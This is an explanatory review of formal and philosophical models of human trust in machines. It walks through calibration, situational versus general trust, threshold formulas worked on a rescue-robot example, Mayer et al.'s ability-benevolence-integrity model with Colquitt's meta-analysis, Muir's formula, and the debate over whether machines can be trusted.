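# Formal models of trust for human-machine teams: context, action sets, and general versus situational trust

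## What is trust in a human-machine team, and why write it as a formula?

A human-machine team is a group of people and machines that communicate and work towards a common goal, such as a driver and a car that steers itself on the motorway, a surgeon and a robotic assistant, or a fighter pilot and the drones that fly ahead of the jet. The people must keep deciding which tasks to leave to the machine and when to take them back. Their trust in the machine influences those decisions, and psychologists, engineers, philosophers and computer scientists have studied it. Some have tried to model trust formally, with variables for the trusting party, the party it depends on, the task and the conditions.

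Terms for human-machine teams are used loosely. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey of the field by Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), distinguishes teaming from human-machine interaction, where a person makes the decisions and operates the machine through an interface, and from human-autonomy teaming, where the machine has its own role and interacts independently with the other members. In practice these categories overlap. *Trusted Partners*, a brief on military AI in the United States by Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), describes a supply convoy in which soldiers drive the lead truck and unmanned trucks follow. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, estimated that such a convoy would put 37 per cent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice does. That reduction depends on soldiers being willing to let the unmanned trucks follow them.

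The National Academies' *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022) warns that a team's shared goals can diverge when conditions change quickly, and that people may distrust a well-performing system because it acts on a wider range of information than they have.

In a hypothetical rescue, a leader works with a ground robot in a damaged building. The leader is the trustor, the party that trusts, and the robot is the trustee. The robot's action set, meaning the actions open to it, consists of mapping a corridor, clearing rubble and carrying a casualty. The context includes whether the air is clear or smoky, the stakes, the time available and any evidence the leader has about the robot. The roles can also be reversed, as when a robot must estimate whether its operator is too tired to steer it. A machine's computed estimate of this kind is usually called artificial trust.

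### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most work on trust in machines starts from Lee and See's (2004) definition in *Trust in automation*. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help the trustor reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Some psychologists instead define trust as a willingness or a behaviour, but Lee and See's definition has the advantage of separating trust from trustworthiness and reliance. Trust is the leader's attitude towards the robot. Trustworthiness is how able and disposed the robot is to do the job. Reliance is what the leader does when she sends the robot down the corridor and stays behind.

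Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The leader believes that the robot mapped the last four corridors correctly, comes to trust it, intends to send it into the fifth, and sends it. But an operator may trust a machine and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Heavy workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect what people do, regardless of what they think of the machine.

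A person may also think poorly of a system and still have to rely on it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They reviewed 22 experiments on people who took advice from AI systems, and argue that a trust questionnaire does not show whether people rely on the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. So a researcher who sees the leader send the robot in has observed reliance, and needs a further argument to conclude that the leader trusts the robot.

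Some philosophers define trust and reliance differently. De Fine Licht, for instance, defends the view that trust is a kind of reliance, while others hold that we can trust only people and merely rely on machines. For understanding nearly all of the experimental work, it is enough to use working definitions of trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour.

### What the trustor stands to lose

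Both parts of "uncertain and vulnerable" matter. If the leader knew that the robot would get through, she would not need to trust it. If she were only testing it in an empty car park, with nobody waiting at the other end, nothing would be at stake. Lee and See add that trust matters most when a machine is too complex for its user to understand fully and no procedure covers the situation, as is usually the case in a rescue.

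Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's trustworthiness, and undertrust is trust that falls short of it. (Lee and See call the shortfall "distrust", but other researchers treat distrust as a separate attitude with its own causes.) The corresponding behaviours are misuse and disuse. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) use "misuse" for overreliance on automation, and link it to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is the rejection of automation that would have helped.

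Lee and See illustrate misuse with accidents. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automatic navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See illustrate disuse with a paper mill where operators rejected the automated controllers, so the mill never got the benefits of using them.

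The Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment at the university that resembles the rescue leader's problem. Researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them students, and had an "Emergency Guide Robot" lead them to a conference room. The robot went into the wrong room and drove in circles for some volunteers, while for others it stopped and an experimenter told them it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway the volunteers had come in through. They followed it regardless of how badly it had performed before, and began to question it only when it made obvious errors during the emergency.

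The researchers interpreted this as overtrust, which is plausible, but they directly observed only reliance. They also suggest that the robot may have become an authority figure under time pressure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, so a result about trust in one context may not hold in another.

Either error can be the larger one. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people who answered quiz-style questions with the help of two AI systems. The teams failed to take correct advice in 3.9 per cent of the cases where it could have helped them, and they gave up a correct answer because of AI advice in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had one. The rate of giving up correct answers rose above 10 per cent when both systems gave the same wrong answer.

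The National Academies committee cites evidence that a team needs more than calibration. If the leader and the robot tend to fail at the same moments, say because smoke blinds them both, knowing exactly when the robot will fail does not help her, since she would do no better herself. It can also make sense to rely on a machine that does a job worse than a person would, if that frees the person for something more important.

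### Why "I trust the robot" is incomplete

Suppose the leader rates her trust in the robot between 0 and 1, separately for each job and each condition of the air. The numbers are made up.

| Action | Clear air | Smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Map a corridor | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Clear rubble | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Carry a casualty | 0.85 | 0.55 |

If somebody asks her whether she trusts the robot, she might reasonably answer with the average, which is 0.80. That number is wrong for five of the six cells, and badly wrong for the one where a life is at stake. Each cell is a case of situational trust, which is trust in a particular trustee to perform a particular action in a particular context. Her overall answer expresses general trust, which is trust in the same trustee with no situation specified. Basic trust is the readiness to trust that she had before she met the robot. Differences in basic trust lead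 one person to lend a stranger a phone and another to refuse.

Lee and See call trust specific when it follows the capability of a single function or mode and changes as conditions change. When specificity is low, a person's trust reflects only the capability of the whole system over the long run, so she can be well calibrated on average and still send the robot into the wrong corridor.

Surveys have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Konaev and colleagues cite a poll of 18,000 adults in which 70 per cent of respondents in China and 25 per cent in the United States said they trust AI. But in an older study of negative attitudes towards robots, Americans had the most positive views. The two studies did not measure quite the same thing, and neither would help a commander predict whether a particular driver will let an unmanned truck follow hers at night.

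A further gap is that the numbers in the table cover only performance trust, which is about whether the trustee is reliable and capable. They leave out moral trust, which is about whether it is sincere and ethical. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) takes this distinction from the researchers Malle and Ullman, who based it on how ordinary people use trust words. When someone asks which of two systems is more trustworthy, the paper advises against ranking them on a single scale.

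### What a formal model is, and what it is for

A formal model of trust has named variables, a rule for combining them and a rule for acting on the result. A very small one is enough to show the idea. Let *t* be the leader's trust that the robot will complete a job, treated as a probability. Let *G* be what she gains, compared with doing the job some other way, if the robot succeeds, and *L* what she loses if it fails. The combining rule is the expected gain from relying on the robot:

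*tG* − (1 − *t*)*L*

She relies on the robot if this value is not negative, which is equivalent to her trust, *t*, being at least *L*/(*G* + *L*). This fraction is the threshold, the least trust at which she will rely on the robot for that action in that context.

Suppose dropping a casualty would be three times as bad as a quick evacuation would be good, so *G* = 1, *L* = 3 and the threshold is 3/4. Her trust is 0.85 in clear air, so she sends the robot, but 0.55 in smoke, so she does not. If she had used her average of 0.80, she would have sent it into the smoke as well. The robot's trusted action set contains each action for which her trust reaches its threshold. If the two lighter jobs, mapping and clearing, have a threshold of 0.5, the set contains all three jobs in clear air but only those two in smoke.

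Now suppose the stretcher team is far away and the casualty cannot wait, so a quick evacuation is worth three times as much. *G* rises to 3 and the threshold falls to 0.5. The leader's trust in the robot in smoke is 0.55, so she sends it in. She trusts it less than she did in clear air but still relies on it, so the formula already separates trust from reliance. It also accounts for vulnerability, because when *L* is zero the threshold is zero and any amount of trust is enough.

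The model has obvious weaknesses. It treats trust as a probability, while Lee and See argue that feeling shapes trust along with calculation. It also assumes that someone can supply *G* and *L*. The model has three different uses, and these weaknesses matter more in some than in others.

One reason to write trust as a formula is that it makes arguments more precise. Two researchers who disagree about whether trust "carries over" between jobs may find, once they write down what varies and what stays fixed, that they were talking about different things. The National Academies committee recommends a formalism of this sort, called the "situation structure". It is usually a two-by-two table that lists the choices open to each of two parties and shows how each one's outcome depends on what the other does. If two experiments have different tables, their results may only appear to conflict. The committee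 also expects such tables to help researchers who build computer simulations of how trust develops.

Another use is to predict what people will do. A designer wants to know whether the leader will still let the robot carry a casualty after she has seen it drop a beam. A model for this purpose must be judged by how well it fits the data, and the small rule above would poorly predict what people did in the Georgia Tech corridor unless someone could explain why the robot's earlier failures had so little effect.

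The remaining use is as a decision procedure for a machine. The model has to run on information the machine has and produce good decisions, but it need not resemble human psychology.

Most models lean towards one of these. Definitions that name the trustor, the trustee, the action and the context mainly serve argument. So do descriptions of what each side can do, although a machine can also use these descriptions to choose among actions. Models that derive situational trust from general trust and compare it with a threshold are closer to decision procedures, because they produce a yes or no answer. Models of how trust moves from one task to another are meant to predict people's trust, and experimenters can test them. Models of artificial trust are entirely decision procedures.

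### One attitude or many judgements

An older disagreement about trust lies behind the choice of variables. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a neighbour whom you trust to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. This is trust to do a particular thing, but you might also trust your neighbour with no task in mind. Everyone accepts that people talk about trust in both ways, but there is disagreement about which kind explains the other.

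Most philosophers who have written on the question start from trust to do a particular thing. On their view, "the leader trusts the robot" summarises, or generalises from, many narrower judgements. Faulkner (2015), in *The Attitude of Trust is Basic*, argues instead that the attitude to the person, or even a trusting outlook directed at no one in particular, explains the narrower cases. "She trusts him" cannot mean that she trusts him to do everything, since there is always a limit, and Faulkner denies that any shorter list of actions captures the meaning either. *Trust within Limits* (2018) proposes a middle position, in which the fundamental notion is trust in someone within a domain.

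These claims are about concepts and do not establish how an actual rescue leader's trust behaves. Lee and See report that psychological studies of trust between people found no reliable relation between global and specific trust. But "global" in those studies meant trust in human nature and institutions, so the finding applies more to basic trust than to general trust in one partner.

Whether a model treats trust as one attitude or as separate judgements has practical consequences. Suppose the robot drops a beam while clearing rubble. If the leader's trust is a single attitude, she should now also hesitate to let it map a corridor. If she holds six separate judgements, only those about rubble need to change. But separate judgements multiply quickly. Twenty actions in ten contexts require two hundred numbers, and a new combination starts with none. A single number is always available, but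 it can be wrong for a particular situation. If the leader had relied on her average, she would have sent the robot into the smoke with a casualty on its back.

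## Which theories of trust between people do the models start from?

Researchers who model trust in machines took most of their variables from five accounts of trust between people, published between 1967 and 1995. These accounts differ on whether trust is one attitude or many judgements, so a modeller who borrows a variable from one of them takes a side on that question, even if unintentionally.

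### Trust as a trait of the trustor

The psychologist Julian Rotter defined trust in 1967 as an expectancy that one can rely on the word or promise of another person or group. An expectancy is a learned belief about what is likely to happen, and it is generalised when a person carries it from familiar situations into new ones. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, point out that Rotter's definition seems to concern trust in a particular party, while his questionnaire measures something closer to a personality trait. Two typical items are about whether parents usually keep their promises and whether it is wise to be cautious with strangers until they have shown they are trustworthy, and neither mentions anyone the respondent has to make a decision about.

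Rotter's score therefore describes only the trustor and measures basic trust. A modeller can use it as a starting value for a rescue leader who has just met her robot and has no other information about it. The score cannot explain why she trusts one robot more than another, or why she lets the same robot map a corridor but not carry a casualty.

*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine, 2007) cites studies in which people with high trust propensity were more honest, offered more help and cheated less. This is a slight problem for modellers, because a variable meant to describe how readily someone trusts others also helps predict how she behaves when others trust her.

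### Trust in someone who holds a role

The sociologist Bernard Barber, in *The Logic and Limits of Trust* (1983), divided trust into three expectations, which Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015), in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, summarise as persistence, technical competence and fiduciary obligation. Persistence is the expectation that the natural and moral order will carry on as before, so people can use the past to predict the future. For example, a patient expects that a drug that worked last year will work this year, and that doctors in general still try to heal people. Technical competence is the expectation that a surgeon can do the operation. Fiduciary obligation is the expectation that she will put her duty to the patient first, and it matters most when the patient cannot judge her competence, such as when they cannot tell whether an operation is necessary.

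Barber also warned that trust need not generalise across roles. A patient may trust a surgeon in the operating theatre and have no opinion of her as a financial adviser. This makes Barber's account more specific than Rotter's, but a surgeon's role still includes many actions, and a patient could reasonably trust her with some of them and not others.

### Trust that grows between partners

John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna, who studied couples, proposed in 1985 that trust in a partner has three components. Predictability is the belief that the partner's behaviour has been consistent. Dependability is the judgement that the partner is the sort of person one can count on when it matters. Faith is the conviction that the partner will go on caring in circumstances the couple has never faced. Rempel and colleagues expected people to reach these in order, first observing behaviour, then inferring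 character from it, and finally going beyond the evidence.

This account gives a modeller a trust variable that changes over time and rests on different evidence at different stages. All three components concern one partner, so the account describes general trust, but they cover different ranges of situations. Predictability covers only situations like those already seen, while faith covers anything that might happen.

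Trust in machines may not develop in the same order as trust between people. An operator often has to use an unfamiliar machine before it has any track record, and in some later research on operators, trust started with faith, moved to dependability and ended with predictability.

Mayer and colleagues argue that predictability alone is not enough for trust, using the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". His staff can predict how he will react to bad news, so they do not bring it to him. A robot that always gets stuck at the same doorway is also predictable. A model that rewards consistency, regardless of what the trustee consistently does, would give both the boss and the robot high scores.

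### Trust as a probability

In 1988, the social scientist Diego Gambetta defined trust as the trustor's subjective probability that another agent will perform a particular action. The trustor estimates this probability before she can monitor the action, and in a context where the action affects what she does herself. In his account, we trust someone when this probability is high enough for us to consider cooperating with him.

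This account is the easiest of the five to turn into a formula, because it gives trust a value between 0 and 1, ties that value to a particular action and implies a threshold. The rescue leader's rule for deciding whether to send in her robot used trust in this sense. *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (Marsh, 1994), an early attempt to build trust into artificial agents, reviews both Barber and Gambetta before setting out its own notation for basic, general and situational trust. More recently, Robbins (2016) proposed a similarly specific sociological definition of trust as a belief about another person's trustworthiness in a particular matter.

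Expressing trust as a probability leaves out the reasons for it. Suppose the leader's trust that the robot will carry a casualty through smoke is 0.55. She might be worried about its camera, or she might suspect that its manufacturer hid a fault in the gripper. Her trust is 0.55 in both cases, but a better camera would help only in the first.

Mayer and colleagues make a different objection, that Gambetta does not clearly separate trust from cooperation. They describe an employee who works with a colleague she does not trust, because a powerful manager would punish him for harming her. To use invented numbers, suppose the colleague would behave well 50 per cent of the time unsupervised and 95 per cent of the time when the manager is watching. If trust is the probability of good behaviour, her trust in him is 0.95. Mayer and colleagues would say that she cooperates because she perceives little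 risk, and that no trust is involved.

Which description is better depends on what the modeller wants to know. The 0.95 figure is right for predicting whether she will cooperate tomorrow, but badly misleading if the manager is about to leave. The same choice arises for a robot arm behind a physical barrier. An operator may stand next to it all day without trusting its software, and a model fitted to her behaviour would greatly overestimate how close she would stand without the barrier.

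### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman wanted to explain why one particular employee trusts another. Mayer and Davis later wrote that they avoided theories about the level of trust in a whole social system because such theories cannot show what a particular party could do to become more trusted.

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something important to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control that party. They acknowledge that this is close to Gambetta's definition but consider the addition of vulnerability critical. They also limit their definition to trust in parties that the trustor perceives as acting with volition, which makes it difficult to apply to machines.

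Trust in this sense has four sources. Propensity is their term for basic trust, which they treat as a stable trait. The others are her perceptions of the trustee:

- Ability is the set of skills that let the trustee have influence in a specific domain.
- Benevolence is how far the trustee wants to do good to this trustor, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is how far the trustee keeps to principles that the trustor finds acceptable.

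Mayer and colleagues confine ability to a domain because skill in one area is poor evidence of skill in another. Their example is an employee with excellent technical skills and little experience dealing with people. His manager might trust him with a difficult analysis but not with the first call to an important customer. They write that the question "Do you trust them?" needs the qualification "trust them to do what?"

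They do not confine benevolence and integrity to a domain in this way, so their account is partly general and partly specific. Subscripts make this easier to see, although Mayer and colleagues do not use them. Let *i* be the trustor, *j* the trustee and *k* the task. Then

*T*ᵢⱼₖ = *f*(*P*ᵢ, *A*ᵢⱼₖ, *B*ᵢⱼ, *I*ᵢⱼ)

where *T* is trust, *P* is propensity, and *A*, *B* and *I* are ability, benevolence and integrity as the trustor perceives them. Only ability has a *k*. A leader who is judging one robot on twenty jobs needs twenty estimates of its ability, but only one each of the other three quantities. That is far cheaper than treating every job as a separate judgement, and it still lets her trust differ from job to job.

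The model can also be used to work out how the leader's trust might change after the robot drops a beam. Mayer and colleagues propose that outcomes affect trust indirectly, by changing the trustor's perceptions of the trustee. If the leader blames the robot's grip, she lowers her estimate of its ability to grip, but her trust in its mapping stays the same. If she decides that the manufacturer lied about the robot's test results, she lowers her estimate of integrity, and her trust falls for every job. Whether a loss of trust carries over from one task to another would then depend largely on what she thinks caused the failure.

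The subscripts are a slight oversimplification, because Mayer and colleagues say context affects all three perceptions (ability, benevolence and integrity). Employees may doubt the integrity of a manager who reverses an earlier decision, then stop doubting it when they learn he was under orders. A protégé may think her mentor less able to advance her career after a change in top management, even though the mentor's skills haven't changed.

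How *f* combines its inputs is left open. Mayer and colleagues say that a perceived lack of any one of the three factors can undermine trust. A well-meaning mentor who does not know whom to talk to can damage a protégé's career, and a brilliant, honest mentor with no attachment to her may use what she confides for the company's benefit. But they also describe a manager of doubtful integrity who repeatedly goes out of his way for one employee, and they do not claim to know whether she will trust him. They suggest that this depends partly on her propensity to trust, so propensity may change how much the other factors count as well as adding to trust directly.

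They also expect integrity to matter most at the start, when the trustor can learn about it from third parties, and benevolence to matter more once she has seen how the trustee treats her.

### Why willingness is not the same as taking the risk

According to Mayer and colleagues, being willing to be vulnerable involves no risk. A person takes a risk only when she acts on that willingness, for example when a supervisor hands an important account to an employee instead of handling it herself. Mayer and colleagues call this act "risk taking in relationship", and it corresponds to reliance.

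They propose that the trustor compares her trust with the risk she perceives in the situation, and acts if her trust is greater. Perceived risk here includes the possible gains and losses and other features of the situation, but excludes her beliefs about this particular trustee. Otherwise her opinion of him would count twice, as both trust and risk.

Keeping the two separate lets the model explain why the same supervisor delegates a small account but keeps a large one, even though her opinion of the employee hasn't changed. The rescue leader's threshold likewise depends on gains and losses, not on how likely the robot is to fail.

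The leader can compare her threshold with her trust because both are probabilities. Mayer and colleagues offer no common scale for trust and risk, so their comparison is a sketch of a decision rule that someone else would have to complete. (The psychologist Morton Deutsch had already put gains, losses and probabilities into an inequality in the 1950s.)

Context therefore affects both trust and the threshold in their model. Smoke lowers the leader's estimate of the robot's ability, which lowers her trust. It may also make a fast evacuation more valuable, which lowers the threshold. The larger effect determines whether she becomes more or less likely to send the robot in. A model with a single "context" term could not separate the two effects.

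### What the evidence from workplaces shows

Colquitt and colleagues tested much of this model in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. They combined 132 independent samples of adults in task-focused settings, taken from 119 articles. The table gives their results for the four sources of trust.

| Source of trust | Samples | People | Correlation with trust | Unique weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
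| Ability | 18 | 3,885 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Benevolence | 20 | 3,326 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Integrity | 35 | 7,284 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Propensity | 10 | 1,514 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The correlations are corrected for the unreliability of the questionnaires. The unique weight is a regression coefficient. It gives the difference in trust, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in that source when the other three stay the same. All four weights were statistically significant, so each source predicts trust separately. Propensity has a small effect even when people have information about the trustee. Colquitt and colleagues note that this may be because trusting people see more good reasons to trust.

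Integrity has nearly the same correlation with trust as ability does, but less than half the weight, because people who rate a colleague high on ability, benevolence or integrity tend to rate him high on all three. The correlations among the three run from 0.62 to 0.68. If we multiply each weight by the matching correlation, integrity's 0.62 correlation with trust breaks down into 0.15 of its own, about 0.26 that it shares with ability, 0.18 that it shares with benevolence and 0.03 that it shares with propensity. The same arithmetic implies that the four sources together account for about 55 per cent of the variance in trust, which is a lot for a psychological model.

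The correlations behind these averages also vary widely between studies. Integrity correlated at 0.67 with trust in leaders but only 0.13 with trust in coworkers. The coworker figure is a rough estimate because it comes from just four samples, totalling 897 people. Colquitt and colleagues suggest that fairness and promise-keeping may matter more when one party has power over the other. Ability also seemed to matter more in manufacturing jobs than in managerial ones, though this comparison also rests on very few studies. Modellers should therefore be wary of treating the weights in the table as constants.

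Trust correlated with risk taking at 0.42, where risk taking included delegating an important task, sharing information openly and choosing not to monitor someone. This supports the claim that willingness leads to action, and the modest size of the correlation supports treating the two as separate. The data did not fit as well with the claim by Mayer and colleagues that ability and integrity affect risk taking only through trust. With trust held constant, ability still had a weight of 0.12 on risk taking and integrity 0.15, compared with 0.25 for trust. Colquitt and colleagues suspect that reciprocity is part of the explanation, since people who are treated fairly and with care feel that they owe something in return. If so, there is little reason to expect the same direct effects when the trustee is a robot. Another possible explanation is that the questionnaires did not measure all of people's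 trust.

Many of the studies measured everything at one time and from the same respondent, which can inflate correlations and cannot show what causes what. A limitation at least as important for this subject is the use of survey items that measure general trust. One item that Colquitt and colleagues quote is "How much trust do you place in your superiors?" Another is about whether the respondent would be comfortable giving top management an unspecified critical task. The ability items cover skill at the job as a whole. The meta-analysis is good evidence that ability, benevolence and integrity matter, but it does not test whether ability has to be judged task by task, which is the part of the model that matters most for deciding what to leave to a machine.

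### Muir's sum

Bonnie Muir made one of the first attempts to carry these theories over to machines, and intended the result to cover trust in both people and machines. Abbass and colleagues give the 1994 formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

*T*ᵢⱼ = *E*ᵢ(*P*ₙ + *P*ₘ) + *E*ᵢ(*TCP*ⱼ) + *E*ᵢ(*FR*ⱼ)

Here *T*ᵢⱼ is the trust of trustor *i* in trustee *j*, and each *E*ᵢ is something that the trustor expects. The terms are Barber's three expectations:

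- *P*ₙ and *P*ₘ are the persistence of the natural order and of the moral social order. The rescue leader expects that batteries will drain at the usual rate in the cold, and that engineers will still try to build safe machines.
- *TCP*ⱼ is technically competent performance. Abbass and colleagues divide competence into routine performance, technical facility and expert knowledge. For the robot these might be driving in a straight line, following the correct procedure when a track slips, and working out which wall is holding up the ceiling.
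- *FR*ⱼ is fiduciary responsibility, the expectation that the trustee will meet its obligations when the trustor cannot check its work. It is not obvious what this means for a robot. The leader may really be forming an expectation about the people who built it.

Muir took predictability, dependability and faith from Rempel and colleagues to describe how a trustor's expectations develop with experience. They do not appear as separate terms. The leader, for example, might begin with faith in the robot's competence and later base the same expectation on the robot's record.

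The persistence term has no *j*, so it is the same for every robot the leader meets. It describes what she expects of the world, and so resembles Rotter's generalised expectancy more than a judgement about a trustee. When she compares two robots, the term cancels out and the comparison depends only on competence and responsibility.

Muir used the separate terms to explain how a designer can find out which expectation is wrong when an operator's trust is badly calibrated, and correct that one. A single trust score would not show which it was. For example, an operator who overestimates a controller's competence needs to see its record of errors, while one who misunderstands what it is responsible for needs a clearer account of its job.

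Adding the terms together is harder to defend. A plain sum assumes that the leader can measure competence and responsibility on the same scale and that a point of one is worth a point of the other. The unequal weights in the meta-analysis are evidence against equal value, at least between people, but weights are easy to add to a formula. A plain sum also assumes that an extra point of competence adds the same amount of trust however irresponsible the trustee is. This assumption is more serious, because it means that enough competence can make up for any amount of irresponsibility.

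Suppose the leader scores two robots out of ten. Robot A is superb at its job, but she has good reason to think its manufacturer conceals faults. Robot B is average in both its ability and its manufacturer's honesty.

| | Competence | Responsibility | Sum | Lower score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Robot B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 25 |

She trusts the two robots equally if her trust is the sum of the scores, as Muir proposes. If her trust is only as high as the lower score, or if she multiplies the scores, she trusts Robot B much more. Those two rules fit Mayer and colleagues' remark that a lack of any one factor can undermine trust. But taking the lower score is probably too strict, because it ignores how good Robot A is at its job, and Mayer and colleagues think some trust can develop even when one factor is weak. A designer could instead set a minimum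 for each score and add the scores only when both are above their minimums.

The sum has a worse problem when the trustee intends harm, because a skilled fraudster is more dangerous than a clumsy one. If responsibility can fall to −1, fraudsters with skill scores of 9 and 5 get sums of 8 and 4, so the more dangerous of the two gets more trust. The product gives −9 and −5, which at least ranks them in the right order.

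The evidence does not settle which rule people follow. In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray (1996) report two experiments in which operators supervised a simulated industrial process and rated their trust in its automation. The ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered them, even if it did not affect the performance of the whole system. This fits the finding that ability weighs heavily in workplace trust. But the operators probably had little reason to doubt the good faith of a simulated plant, and if their expectation of good faith hardly varied, it could not explain differences in their trust. Colquitt and colleagues also leave the question open, because they tested only the separate effect of each factor. The studies they combined rarely reported the data needed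 to test whether one factor changes the effect of another.

The formula also has no subscript for the task or the conditions, so even a correct sum would give the leader only an average across tasks and conditions. It leaves out Barber's warning about roles. Including it would require at least one more subscript on competence, and the leader would then need evidence of the robot's performance at each task.

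## Can a machine be trusted in the sense in which a person is?

Muir's formula includes a term for fiduciary responsibility, but a robot seems unable to have obligations to anyone. Many philosophers deny that people can trust a robot at all. A modeller can set this dispute aside by using a working definition of trust, but still has to know which variables that describe people are meaningful when the trustee is a machine.

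### The objection from betrayal

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from "mere reliance" in 1986. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, illustrates the distinction with a lecturer who notices that a colleague passes the door at five to twelve every day and starts using him as a signal to leave for class. If the colleague doesn't pass one day, the lecturer may be disappointed but has no complaint against him. If the colleague had promised to knock and didn't, the lecturer could feel betrayed. Baier took the possibility of betrayal as the sign of trust, and held that we can only rely on objects, not trust them.

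Richard Holton (1994) argued that trust is reliance together with a readiness to feel betrayed if the trustee lets us down. This readiness belongs to what he calls the participant stance, in which we praise people, blame them and hold them responsible. Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, recounts Holton's example of a shop owner who hires a former petty criminal. The owner trusts the new employee in order to draw him back into the moral community, not because he has proved reliable. A model that equates trust with a probability of good behaviour would not capture this kind of trust, but it is hard to see what the equivalent would be with a robot.

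Philosophers disagree about what a trustor must see in the trustee. Baier said goodwill. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism alone. Karen Jones later suggested that a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a reason to act, while Katherine Hawley's account requires a commitment. All these accounts require a trustee with motives or commitments, which can be a firm or government as well as a person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jones as writing in 1996 that only agents, "natural or artificial", can be trusted. On her view, a machine could qualify if it became an agent of the right kind.

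Abbass and colleagues start from a more demanding premise, that a machine must have its own concept of trust before anyone can trust it. Until then, people only have confidence in its performance, and when it fails they regard its makers as untrustworthy. Abbass and colleagues call this a guiding principle and accept that other researchers may see such cases as a different form of trust. The premise is hard to defend as a general rule, because people trust dogs, which presumably have no concept of trust.

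*Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) raises the separate difficulty that a machine has nothing to lose. It adds that engineers who apply "trust" to machines often replace vulnerability with risk, which is easier to express as a probability. The rescue leader's formula, *tG* − (1 − *t*)*L*, makes this replacement. It can include the harm of dropping a casualty, but it has no term for whether the trustee shares the danger. Sharing the danger gives a human rescuer under the same cracked ceiling his own reasons to be careful, which the robot lacks.

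### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen accepts betrayal as a sign of trust but denies that only people can betray us. After earthquakes, people describe feeling betrayed by the ground. They still have to rely on it, so they must have lost something other than reliance. Nguyen thinks they have lost the ability to walk without wondering whether the ground will hold.

Nguyen therefore defines trusting X to do P as having an attitude of not questioning that X will do P. Someone with this attitude tends to accept immediately that X will do P and to deflect doubts about it, though strong evidence can overcome both tendencies. He explains that we feel betrayed when trusted things fail because we have built them into our own functioning, much as we do our hands and memory. A collapsing bookshelf is annoying, but a car whose steering fails is shocking, because the driver had stopped treating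 it as something separate to be monitored.

Nguyen rejects the objection that the driver really trusts the manufacturer. He argues that a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope needs to know what has happened to that rope, and that the manufacturer's intentions are irrelevant. He presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside the forms that require an agent, and he does not claim that objects deserve moral criticism.

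The difference between relying and not questioning can be added to the rescue leader's formula. Suppose she can watch the robot's camera feed while it carries a casualty. Watching takes her away from other work, at a cost of 0.3, but lets her prevent half of the losses. These numbers are made up. With *G* = 1 and *L* = 3, as before, watching saves her (1 − *t*) × 0.5 × 3 on average, which is more than 0.3 only if her trust is below 0.8. If it is below 0.72, she should not send the robot even if she watches. The old threshold of 0.75 has become two thresholds:

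| Trust that the robot will succeed | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.72 | Do not send it |
| From 0.72 to 0.80 | Send it and watch |
| Above 0.80 | Send it and stop watching |

Her trust in the robot is 0.85 in clear air, so she can look away. In the urgent case, where *G* is 3, she should send it into the smoke even though her trust is only 0.55, but keep watching. Nguyen would call the urgent case reliance without trust.

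The calculation shows when it is reasonable to stop questioning, but it does not describe trust in Nguyen's sense, which is a disposition not to keep redoing the calculation. A model of that attitude would need to have the leader keep her estimate until the evidence against it is strong enough.

Nguyen's definition covers trust in machines, but it does not itself distinguish trust from complacency. The Airbus pilots who left the autopilot in control as it crashed the aircraft may have trusted it in this sense. A designer might reasonably prefer operators who keep questioning a machine while relying on it. The definition also changes what betrayal means. Nguyen describes the reaction to a failed object as a kind of alienation, whereas the lecturer whose colleague broke his promise can blame the colleague.

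### Trust as a useful shortcut

Lewis and Marsh (2022), in *What is it like to trust a rock?*, suggest that debates over whether AI can be trusted may miss the point, because people are already deciding for themselves whether to trust it and could use help. They take a functionalist perspective, asking what trust does for the person who trusts, and regard it as a heuristic, a shortcut for making decisions. On this view, the rescue leader can use the same shortcut for a new robot as for a new colleague, even if only the colleague could betray her.

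In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, which Abbass and colleagues summarise, people with no experience of an automated aid tended to assume it was trustworthy. After working with it, they used it too little, even when it performed better than they did. Continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own eliminated this disuse. The researchers could improve people's decisions without settling whether the attitude behind them was "real" trust.

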